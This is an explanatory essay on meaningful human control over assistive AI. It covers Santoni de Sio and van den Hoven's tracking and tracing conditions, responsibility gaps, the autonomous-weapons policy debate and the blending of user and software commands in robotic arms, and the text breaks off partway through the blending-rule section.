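# Meaningful human control over assistive AI, and the difference between a tool and an agent

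## What is an assistive AI system, and why ask who controls it?

An assistive AI system helps a person with a task or decision that remains that person's own. It may give advice, share control of a movement, or act on the person's behalf. Software that reads a chest X-ray for a doctor is assistive because the diagnosis is still hers to make and to defend to the patient. The definition excludes software that sorts parcels overnight in a warehouse, since no particular person has a decision at stake in where each parcel goes.

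The doctor's diagnostic aid is an example of a system that gives advice. It processes a scan, displays a probable finding, perhaps with a confidence score, and stops there. The doctor then accepts the finding, rejects it or orders another test. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a survey of how people have controlled machines since the steam engine, places such systems late in that history, when machines that used to execute instructions began to generate suggestions and people's work shifted from operating details to value judgements. Its example is IBM's Watson in cancer treatment. The survey also warns that people may rely too heavily on a machine once it is more accurate than an experienced human.

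Shared control is quite different. Suppose a person with paralysis uses a robotic arm to lift a cup and drink. She might steer it with a joystick under her chin or an implant that picks up signals from her brain, and the resulting command is coarse. Software estimates what she is reaching for and adds a correction, and the motors follow a blend of her command and the correction. Neither one alone would explain the path of the hand. She also never sees a finished proposal that she can accept or reject.

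The remaining form is delegated action, in which a user gives a task to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with limited human direction. For example, a user asks an agent to arrange a trip, and the agent compares flights, picks a hotel, enters the card details and pays. The trip and the money are the user's, but the user may not have taken any of these steps.

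These forms overlap. If the diagnostic aid also writes the report and sends it unless the doctor objects within an hour, it is close to delegated action. If the travel agent stops before every payment, it is close to giving advice. The form of help depends on how a person and a system work together, so the same software can fall under more than one heading.

### Autonomy and the loop

A system's autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human involvement, which is distinct from how much it is able to do. A thermostat runs all winter without anyone touching it, although it can do almost nothing. A diagnostic model that produces a finding only when a doctor asks for one has little autonomy, even if it is very capable.

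Liu and Xu use "autonomy" somewhat differently, to contrast it with automation. In their usage, automation applies fixed rules to predefined tasks and gives deterministic results, usually without AI. Autonomous systems are AI-driven and perform tasks without human intervention in a specific operating context. The contrast reflects a real difference in how well people can explain what a system does. Engineers wrote the movement sequences of early industrial robots such as the Unimate in advance, and could change them by changing the code. Adaptive cruise control adjusts to radar readings, but within rules that a person can still follow. When a system derives its decisions from large amounts of data, often neither the user nor the engineer can explain a given output. For questions of control, though, the plainer sense of autonomy is probably more useful, since a simple machine can also do harm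 when nobody is watching it.

People often describe human involvement by its position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches while the system runs and can intervene. A human out of the loop does neither while the system runs. The traveller can occupy any of these positions with the same agent: she can confirm every booking, follow the bookings on her phone and cancel if needed, or go to bed and read the itinerary in the morning. The doctor with her diagnostic aid is in the loop, at least formally. The user of the robotic arm fits the scheme badly because she and the software produce the actions together, many times a second, so she is neither approving nor supervising them.

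These positions are an unreliable scale of control, because a person "in the loop" may still have little control over what the system does. This problem showed up early in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes for delegates at UN talks in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard a machine that applies force with no human control as unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

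An operator who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light goes on is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without him. But if he presses it every time by reflex, without knowing what makes the light go on, an electrical relay could replace him without changing any shot. A doctor who clicks "accept" on the hundredth scan of the day may be in much the same position, and so may a traveller who taps "approve" to dismiss a notification.

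What would the operator need in addition? Roff and Moyes offer a list which they describe as a working tool and not as a definitive account:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, about how the technology works and about the context of use.
- Someone should act in time, and there should be a capacity to intervene in time.
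- Some person or persons should be accountable, to a certain standard.

Several of these conditions concern more than the machine. Predictability depends partly on the setting. A diagnostic aid that performs steadily on one hospital's patients may behave unpredictably on another's, with no change to the software, and a doctor who does not know this lacks information she needs for control. Reliability, for Roff and Moyes, includes failing gracefully. A robotic arm that loses its signal while holding a cup of hot tea should come to rest rather than finish the movement at full speed. Liu and Xu also require that the human choice change the outcome. If a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's finding, there must be a way to revise it, and the revised result must be the one that takes effect.

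Even a person who has all this may find it hard to use. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of a research handbook, describes three obstacles. Machines can work faster than people can respond, so the driver of a partly automated car may regain control too late to use it. Many AI systems, especially those that use deep neural networks, are hard for even their designers to understand. And developers, manufacturers, employers and regulators all shape what a system does before it reaches its user, but none of them oversees the whole.

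A person can also be absent while the system runs and still have a good deal of control, which the loop vocabulary tends to hide. Roff and Moyes place human control before, during and after the use of a weapon, from design and training through to accountability. They also allow that where a system runs faster than people can react, the timely intervention may come from another system or process rather than a human. The sleeping traveller who has set a spending limit, excluded overnight flights and allowed only fares with free cancellation is out of the loop, but she arguably controls her trip better than someone who approves forty bookings without reading them.

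### The responsibility gap

One reason to ask who controls a system is that control and responsibility usually go together. We ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for the harm it causes because that person could have foreseen and prevented it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn break this link. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left its makers, neither they nor its operator can fully predict what it will do in a new situation. Blaming them for it seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense either. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Abbink and colleagues, drawing on later work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, use the term in a slightly weaker sense, for situations where it is inherently difficult to attribute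 responsibility to human agents. The difference matters in practice because better records and clearer contracts may help when the responsible person is hard to find, but will not by themselves help when there is no such person.

### From weapons to assistants

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. Abbink and colleagues credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with making the phrase prominent. From 2013, Article 36 circulated reports and policy papers urging that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. By 2014, according to Liu and Xu, the phrase was a central theme of discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

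Many states warmed to the idea of meaningful human control faster than they had to calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. Abbink and colleagues suggest three reasons. Requiring control still allows a weapon to have some autonomous functions, provided that people can control them. Governments and the public can understand the idea without technical training. It also let negotiators set aside the old dispute over where "automation" ends and "autonomy" begins, and discuss what kind of control people should have.

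The term "meaningful human control" is vague, partly on purpose. Roff and Moyes write that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the parties still need to define the concept. They leave open whether people should control the weapon or the wider situation in which it is used, how far designers can build human control into the technology, and how much present practice should count as a standard, given that human control over existing weapons is already limited. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had tried to specify what the concept requires a year earlier, in a 2015 primer. They asked for operators who make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the whole notion as subjective and ambiguous.

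In November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The expert group that drafts the instrument will also recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the phrase "meaningful human control" has spread to other fields. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce applies it to automated vehicles, recommender and decision-support systems, and robots in surgery and care, as well as to the military. A general theory that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018 largely made this broader use possible. They did not coin the term, though some writers credit them with it. In this broader use, human control is meaningful when it meets the theory's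 two conditions, tracking and tracing. Roughly, the system must respond to human reasons, and some person must understand it well enough to fairly take responsibility for what it does.

The operator of a weapon exercises control largely for the sake of the people it might kill, while the user of a robotic arm does so in large part for her own sake. If the software overrides her and brings a cup to her lips when she meant to put it down, nobody is hurt and there is no responsibility gap, but something has still gone wrong because the action was supposed to be hers.

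More human control is not always better. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating it, and point out that self-driving cars would avoid the problem of drunk driving. If we judge arrangements by their results, there might even be a duty to replace human operators wherever machines protect people better. But they also ask whether it is acceptable at all to remove human agency from decisions that affect people's rights, or from relationships with an ethical character of their own, such as nursing.

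One natural compromise is to let the degree of control depend on the stakes. Liu and Xu propose that AI may decide alone in low-risk routine work such as data entry, may make proposals under human supervision in medium-risk cases such as online shopping suggestions, and must only support humans, who make the final decision, in high-risk operations such as surgical robotics. This seems sensible for the doctor, but it is much less clear how it would apply to the person with the robotic arm, where a mistake can scald someone but the arm is hardly usable unless the software settles part of every movement. The traveller's agent is also hard to classify, because it may move from a harmless search to an expensive, irreversible payment within a few seconds, during what she thinks of as one task.

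So a rule about who presses the button will not be enough. Three questions need answers. What does control over an assistive system require, if a person's presence is not sufficient and may not always be necessary? Is such a system better understood as a tool that a person uses, or as an agent that acts in the person's place? And if machines come to calculate better than the people they assist, do judgement and empathy remain distinctively human?

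## What makes human control meaningful?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for an answer in the philosophy of free will. Philosophers of free will have long asked when people control their actions well enough to deserve praise or blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a similar standard can apply when a machine carries out part of the action, and they derive the tracking and tracing conditions from it.

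Their choice of starting point matters because some theories of free will would make control through machines look hopeless. Libertarians about free will hold that people are responsible only because they have a special power to act outside the ordinary chain of causes. No machine has such a power, so on this view a decision handed to a machine may be under nobody's control. Sceptics about free will think that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has causes like any other event. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume required only that the action come from the person's own desires and character. But someone with a severe mental disorder may also act on his own desires, and we often excuse him. Recent compatibilists therefore require a capacity for rational control.

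### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory from a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action be her own and be moderately responsive to reasons.

A process is reason-responsive if it can recognise reasons for and against an act and produce behaviour to match, over a wide enough range of situations. Imagine two doctors who each correctly prescribe penicillin to the same patient. One has checked the patient's record for allergies. The other prescribes penicillin for every sore throat and never opens the record. If the record had listed an allergy, only the first doctor would have prescribed something else. Reason-responsiveness depends on what a process would do in other circumstances,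 even if those circumstances never arise and the doctor has no power to bring them about. A person with agoraphobia can fail this test in a different way, by recognising a reason but being unable to act on it. She sees someone in the street whom she could rescue without serious risk, agrees that she ought to help, and still cannot go outside.

The ownership requirement deals with people who respond to reasons that somebody else has planted in them, for example through brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. To own the process by which she decides, a person must have taken responsibility for it. She must believe, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects. A person can own even a very poor decision process. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random,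 so she cannot blame it for the outcome.

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on what happens inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by drawing on philosophers who regard tools and surroundings as parts of human thinking. If a machine is part of the process through which a person acts, we can ask whether the whole process, including the machine, responds to reasons and whether it belongs to someone.

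### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for a partly mechanical process to respond to reasons. Nozick wanted to explain why a true, well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. In their example, a viewer watches Federer come close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, then goes to make coffee. While she is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. She returns, sees Federer serve for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play resumes and Federer wins, so her belief is true and well supported, but she does not know that he won.

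According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P only if four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition because she would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost. The fourth condition covers similar situations in which P is still true but other details differ, so it isn't redundant even when P is true and S already believes it. A belief that meets the third and fourth conditions "tracks" the fact, much as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

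The same conditionals apply to a machine. Suppose a military unit uses a sensor system to check whether there are children at a target. If there were no children, the system should not report any, and if there were, it should report them. These conditions allow systems that work with probabilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

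To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the reasons of the relevant people as well as to the facts. The user of the robotic arm might be reaching for a cup of tea when a friend tells her that the milk has gone off, so she no longer wants the tea. If the arm still brings the cup to her mouth, its movement no longer responds to any reason of hers, even if its sensors located the cup perfectly. The condition requires the system to respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this requirement to a person acting under a potent drug or a phobia, whose mind still causes what she does but who lacks the kind of control that makes her responsible.

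A system can produce good results without meeting the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It labelled every new picture correctly, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. To track the right property, it would have to tell wolves from huskies against many different backgrounds, including ones that never appeared in its test pictures.

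### The tracing condition

The tracing condition adapts the idea of ownership. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been unable to drive carefully, but we still hold him responsible if he chose to drink knowing that he would drive home. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else, for instance if a person secretly drugged his tea.

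Tracing responsibility for what a complicated machine does usually involves many people. Modern aircraft, for example, have collision-avoidance systems that pilots follow by default in a split-second emergency, though they can override them. A pilot whose equipment prevents him from doing what he ought to do may still be responsible if he could have checked it beforehand and did not. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did the job badly, the responsibility may lie with that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult.

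The condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The second is that others may legitimately react morally to that person because of how the system affects the world and because of the person's own role in it.

The condition requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers are well aware of its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Nobody intends to misuse it. Together, the two groups have all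 the required knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no individual has both, and the result is a responsibility gap.

An organisation cannot close such a gap just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski (2025) makes this point in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, using the example of the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition unless she also had suitable training and a practical way to act on her responsibility. Who deserves blame after such an accident is a separate question. Kozlovski also notes that, by design, the theory does not specify how much understanding is enough. In some settings, knowing how a system usually behaves may be enough, while others may require expert knowledge of its inner workings.

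### A diagnostic aid that reads the wrong thing

An invented case shows how the two conditions work for assistive AI. Suppose a manufacturer trains the doctor's diagnostic aid on 1,000 chest X-rays from one hospital. Half come from a portable scanner used for patients who are too ill to move, and 450 of these 500 patients have pneumonia. The other half come from a fixed scanner in the outpatient clinic, where only 50 of 500 patients have it. The portable scanner prints a small letter in the corner of every image. The aid has learned to report pneumonia when the letter is there and a clear chest when it is not, which gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 images.

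Then the clinic replaces its fixed scanner with a second portable one. Every outpatient image now has the letter, so the aid reports pneumonia in every outpatient, although nine in ten do not have it.

The aid failed the tracking condition from the start, when it was still 90 per cent accurate. It would have reported pneumonia for a patient with healthy lungs on the portable scanner and no pneumonia for a patient who had it on the fixed scanner, so it fails both of Nozick's conditionals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can sometimes secure tracking by changing a machine's surroundings rather than the machine, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. That would not help here, because if the hospital used the aid with only one of the original scanners, the aid would return the same answer for every patient.

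Whether the hospital has lost control also depends on what the doctor does, because in this theory the "system" includes the people and institutions around the software. If she studies each image before reading the aid's report, her diagnoses may still depend on the condition of her patients' lungs, though the aid contributes nothing. If she accepts nearly every report, she and the aid together are responding to a printed letter.

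To see how tracing can fail, suppose the manufacturer's engineers noticed the effect of the letter and described it in a technical document, but regard diagnosis as the doctor's business. The doctor fully accepts that she must defend the diagnosis, but she has seen only the 90 per cent figure. The engineers and the doctor are in the same position as the programmers and the commanders. The hospital could fix this without changing the software, by making sure that she learns about the letter. The aid would then meet the tracing condition, but the tracking problem would remain, and she would presumably stop using it. Conversely, another aid might respond to real signs of disease in all sorts of images while nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer both understood it and felt answerable for its use. It would probably do a lot of good until some change made it unreliable, and nobody would be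 in a position to notice that change.

### Control for bad ends

Now suppose the doctor learns about the letter but keeps using the aid because her clinic earns money for every case of pneumonia it treats. She understands what the software does, she knows her patients would be right to be angry with her, and the aid gives her the results she wants. It would be odd to say the aid is out of control.

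Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. In their example, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to. Both conditions for meaningful human control are met, and she is plainly guilty. On their view, such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

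This fits a little awkwardly with their definition of tracking, which refers to the *relevant* human moral reasons. They acknowledge that deciding which reasons are relevant takes a moral judgement, so people who accept the definition may still disagree about whether a given system satisfies it. In the commander's case, they treat her wrong reasons as the relevant ones. But the people who drew up the laws of war also had reasons, and it is not obvious why those should be excluded.

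### Whose reasons count?

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons belong to humans, who may be users, designers, legislators or policy-makers. For instance, an automated car should obey a public authority's traffic rules even when its driver would prefer it to break them.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later tried to organise these reasons. In an example that Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes, a car steers right. We might explain this by the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her intention to go home, her plan to get to bed early, or her general aim of doing well at work. The first reason is "proximal", meaning simple and close in time to the action, and the later ones are progressively more "distal". In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) also places society's norms and values at the distal end, and explains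 that distal reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, while proximal reasons concern how it applies one.

The ordering can also serve as a rule for settling conflicts. Kozlovski reports a simple version that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for automated cars. The car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a driver called Lucy wants to steer, and the car lets her. Later, its sensors detect that she is not slowing down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, so the car takes over.

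The rule gives a sensible result for Lucy, but it would work badly for the robotic arm. Suppose the arm's user has resolved to lose weight and now tries to reach for a biscuit. Her resolution is more distal than her intention to reach, so an arm that followed the rule would not move. Most people would find this intolerable, because she is entitled to change her mind about biscuits. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio probably did not intend the rule to extend so far, and they leave it to public and political debate to decide which distal reasons a given system should follow.

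Veluwenkamp thinks a more basic problem with this literature is that "reason" has no settled meaning in it. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, typically a belief together with a desire. The two often coincide, but they can differ when someone makes a mistake. If the doctor mistakes an old scar on the X-ray for pneumonia and orders antibiotics, she has a motivating reason to order them but no normative reason. An aid that tracked her motivating reasons would help her with the order, while one that tracked her normative reasons would warn her about the scar. Several writers who have tried to turn the tracking condition into engineering requirements speak of intentions, plans and goals, which are closer to motivating reasons.

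Veluwenkamp argues that motivating reasons are the wrong kind for systems to track. The tracking condition owes much of its appeal to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, which explain why we excuse people who act from an irresistible addiction. A person with such an addiction does act on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it, but she cannot act on the facts that count against taking it. If responsibility depended on responding to motivating reasons, she would count as responsible. An account of control that relies on these theories should therefore require systems to track normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action.

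This correction leads to a second difficulty. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it applies to everyone in the same circumstances, and agent-relative if it refers essentially to the person who has it. That a visit would make an old woman happy is an agent-neutral reason to visit her. That she is *my* mother is an agent-relative one. Classical utilitarianism, which says that we should produce as much happiness as possible, implies that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues that the account of meaningful human control conflicts with every theory of this kind, in three steps:

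- An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm. Imagine that we defined control as always choosing the option with the fewest casualties. The aim is admirable, but if the system then killed someone unjustly, the definition would not help us find the responsible person.
- According to its defenders, the tracking condition plays an important part in identifying that person. The people whose reasons a system tracks are supposed to be the people in control of it.
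- If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this part. That a pedestrian would be hurt is a reason to brake, and it is as much a reason for the car's designer as for its operator. Tracking that reason does not point to either of them.

According to Veluwenkamp, defenders could reply in three ways. They could reject the view that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit a theory of engineering design to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons after all, since these belong to particular people by definition, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility that made the account attractive. Or they could stop using the tracking condition to identify who is responsible and use the tracing condition for that instead. Veluwenkamp finds this last reply the most plausible.

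This last reply seems to require little change to the 2018 theory, because its definition of tracking left open whose reasons had to count. The passages that Veluwenkamp cites for the second step come from later work on automated vehicles. But tracking normative reasons would change what we conclude about the commander and her unlawful attack. The facts that make the attack wrong are normative reasons against it, and her weapon does not respond to them, so it would presumably fail the tracking condition. She would still be responsible through tracing, but we would have to say that a weapon that did precisely what she wanted was not under meaningful human control.

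Kozlovski raises an objection closer to everyday assistance. A man with a gambling addiction tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he plans to spend his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision normatively, so a car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse to go, but it is far from clear that it should. If a passenger wants to drive over his neighbour's flower bed in revenge, however, we probably do want the car to refuse. A theory based only on whether the person has good reasons cannot distinguish these cases.

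Engineers already define an "operational design domain" for automated cars, the set of conditions in which the automation should function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose adding an explicit *moral* operational design domain, which may help. As Kozlovski explains, it could forbid a car to leave the road except in an emergency, and forbid it to evaluate a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. Such a car would not drive through the flower bed, but it would take the gambler to the casino. For the robotic arm, the designers might let the software correct for spills and collisions while leaving what the user eats and drinks entirely to her. Somebody still has to set these limits and defend them, but they can do so in advance and in public.

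### Reasons that do not settle what to do

Even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count and which kinds, those reasons might not favour any one option. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that neither condition allows for it. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither has to be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal, because then a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the choice, and it usually does not. Medicine has many cases like this, such as the choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without the pain.

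Tracking becomes difficult in these cases because a system that recommends an option has to get from the reasons to a choice. The obvious method is to score each reason and add up the scores. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. The officer has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer can assign a number to each, but the numbers imply a common unit that may not exist. More data and computing power would not reveal a best answer if there is none. Focusing on normative reasons does not avoid the problem, since they are often the reasons that leave the choice open. Narrowing the system's moral domain still leaves such ties within it. The ordering from proximal to distal could break them only if it assigned each reason a value on a single scale.

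The difficulty for tracing concerns explanation. Suppose an AI system recommends that a donor organ go to patient A rather than patient B, and the doctor must answer for the decision. The system reports that A is younger. That is a real reason, but B may have children to look after or a better chance of recovery, and the doctor needs to know why the system favored A's advantages over B's. If the reasons did not settle the matter, the only explanation may be a trade-off that the designers built in. Kozlovski worries that a doctor who finds both options reasonable will see no ground for contesting the recommendation and will gradually stop regarding such decisions as hers. He allows that a less complete explanation might be enough to check that the system did not act on a clearly unacceptable reason, such as a patient's race.

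Several remedies are possible, but researchers have not worked out how any of them would apply to meaningful human control. Some philosophers think that underdetermined choices arise from vague standards. If so, designers could make the standard more precise, for example by defining the best treatment as the one that gives the most years free of severe pain. This produces an answer, but the designers have then made a choice that patients might have made differently. Ruth Chang argues that the options in such cases are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal, and that a person can give herself a new reason to choose one of them by committing to it. Her view suggests that an assistive system could lay out the options that are on a par and leave the commitment to the person. Others have proposed that AI systems should make no recommendation at all in such cases. Kozlovski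 objects that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. That seems right for a system meant to pick an option, but less of a problem for one that can still eliminate bad options.

### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026) raises a different objection to the tracking condition. In his example, he keeps his office thermostat set to 72°F (about 22°C). One day he expects a colleague with a medical condition who may fall ill in a cold room. This gives him a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. A smarter thermostat that adjusts the room to his own body might even cool it because he is wearing a thick sweater. If he forgets to change the setting, he has failed his colleague but has not lost control of the thermostat. Wood concludes that a system can be under meaningful control without tracking the relevant moral reasons.

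Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a fairly good reply in their example of the unlawful attack. They say the commander's weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the reasons of the person who deploys it, and by that standard the thermostat meets it too. The thermostat example is a bigger problem for Veluwenkamp's reading, because the colleague's illness is a clear case of a normative reason.

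Wood's larger claim is that people can control a system without watching it. Following Sean Welsh, he distinguishes the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, from the "policy loop", in which people set them, and he thinks control depends on the second. For example, an anti-tank weapon that identifies its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations might be able to tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home. She can also limit its range, make it switch itself off after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Each restriction rules out some of the mistakes the weapon could make, and nobody needs to supervise it after launch. Wood adds that the commander must act in good faith and be competent to use the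 weapon, and that the weapon must not go on learning once it is in the field.

The two sides are closer on the main point than they appear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think a person can control an action without being near it in space or time. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would need to assess before every deployment, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could shut it down at once. They do not think we can assume commanders will manage this just because the rules require it. So the competence Wood asks for may be quite rare.

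Wood calls a system "will-extending" if a person decides what should happen and uses the system to bring it about, and "will-offloading" if it leads the person to hand over the decision. The anti-tank weapon can be will-extending even though nobody supervises it. His main example of will-offloading is decision-support software, even though it only makes recommendations and a human takes every final step. Because the recommendation comes first, it frames the person's thinking, and people who trust the software more than themselves will tend to defer to it. If he is right, the doctor who approves every diagnosis may have less control than the sleeping traveller. Wood does not claim that all decision aids cause will-offloading, and he says that design and training make a large difference. How often people defer in practice is an empirical question.

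Limits set in advance work best when a person can say beforehand what would count as a bad result. The traveller can do this fairly well for a hotel booking, but less well for a long, open-ended task given to an agent. An engineer can and should cap the speed and force of the robotic arm's every movement. But settings that the user chooses in the morning can't predict whether she will want the cup or the biscuit in the afternoon.

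### What the phrase leaves open

Some of these disagreements may come from the phrase "meaningful human control". Robbins, whom both Kozlovski and Wood cite, finds that each of the three words can have several meanings. "Meaningful" could describe the control, or it could describe the human, so that only a person with the right training would qualify. It could also refer to the things in life over which people most want to keep control. The "human" might be the designer, the operator, the government, or the person about whom the system makes its decisions. The "control" might be over the training data, the system's inputs, its outputs, or whether anyone should use it for a given purpose at all.

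Changing the wording has not solved the problem. Wood reports that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states felt the older phrase had become too political. In engineering, Calvert complains that interpretations have diverged further as more fields have adopted the idea, and that it still gives too little explicit guidance to people who build safety-critical systems.

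The different meanings lead to different measures for the diagnostic aid. The manufacturer controls the training data and could have removed the printed letter from the images before training. The hospital controls which scanners feed the aid and how much time the doctor has for each image. The doctor controls whether she looks at the X-ray before or after reading the report. The patient has the most at stake, but she can ask for a second opinion only if someone tells her that software helped produce the first.

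## How is control divided between a person and an assistive device?

The user of a robotic arm can't check the software's contribution separately, the way a doctor can check a report written by software. So to judge how much of a movement is hers, we have to look at how the device combines her command with the software's.

She needs the software because she cannot send the arm enough information by herself. A robotic hand can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but a joystick can control only two of these movements at a time. Users have to press a button to switch to the others, as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. People who have these arms generally do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. The problem is worse with a brain–computer interface, which translates brain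 activity into commands for a device, because brain signals are noisy and vary a great deal even within one person.

Designers can divide control in several ways. In a 2018 experiment, *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven able-bodied volunteers drank from a cup while wearing a motorised arm exoskeleton. They started each step, such as reaching or grasping, with a brain signal or an eye movement, and the exoskeleton carried it out. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, the software in brain-controlled wheelchairs and similar devices mainly makes emergency stops, avoids obstacles and handles part of the navigation. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe robotic arms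 that rotate the hand or set its grip while the person positions it. Continuous blending, in which the person and the software steer the same movement at the same time, raises the hardest questions.

### Inferring the goal

To help with a movement, the software needs to estimate where the movement should end. Suppose its camera has recognised a glass 40 degrees to the right of straight ahead and a jug 60 degrees to the left. The user pushes the joystick 10 degrees to the right, which is 30 degrees from the glass and 70 from the jug.

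Suppose the software assumes that a command becomes half as likely for every extra 20 degrees between its direction and the direction of the user's goal. Then this command is four times as likely if she wants the glass as if she wants the jug. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the software now gives the glass a probability of 80 per cent. It updates this figure with every new command.

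Javdani and colleagues assume that people act fairly efficiently to reach their goal. When a command moves the device closer to an object, their software raises the probability that the object is the goal, and it repeats this calculation 50 times a second. Other devices use neural networks that learn to recognise intentions from muscle signals or eye movements. Farhadi and colleagues note that these networks can be very accurate but perform poorly on intentions missing from their training data.

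### The blending rule

The usual way to combine the two commands is a weighted average:

command = a × machine + (1 − a) × user

The number a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the machine does. In many designs a rises with the machine's confidence about the goal. If the designers have set a to 0.7 for a confidence of 80 per cent, the arm in the example moves at

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 degrees.

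This is only nine degrees from the glass, although the user steered at 10 degrees. If she wanted the glass, a rough push got her most of the way. Real devices often blend speeds or forces instead of angles, but the arithmetic is the same.

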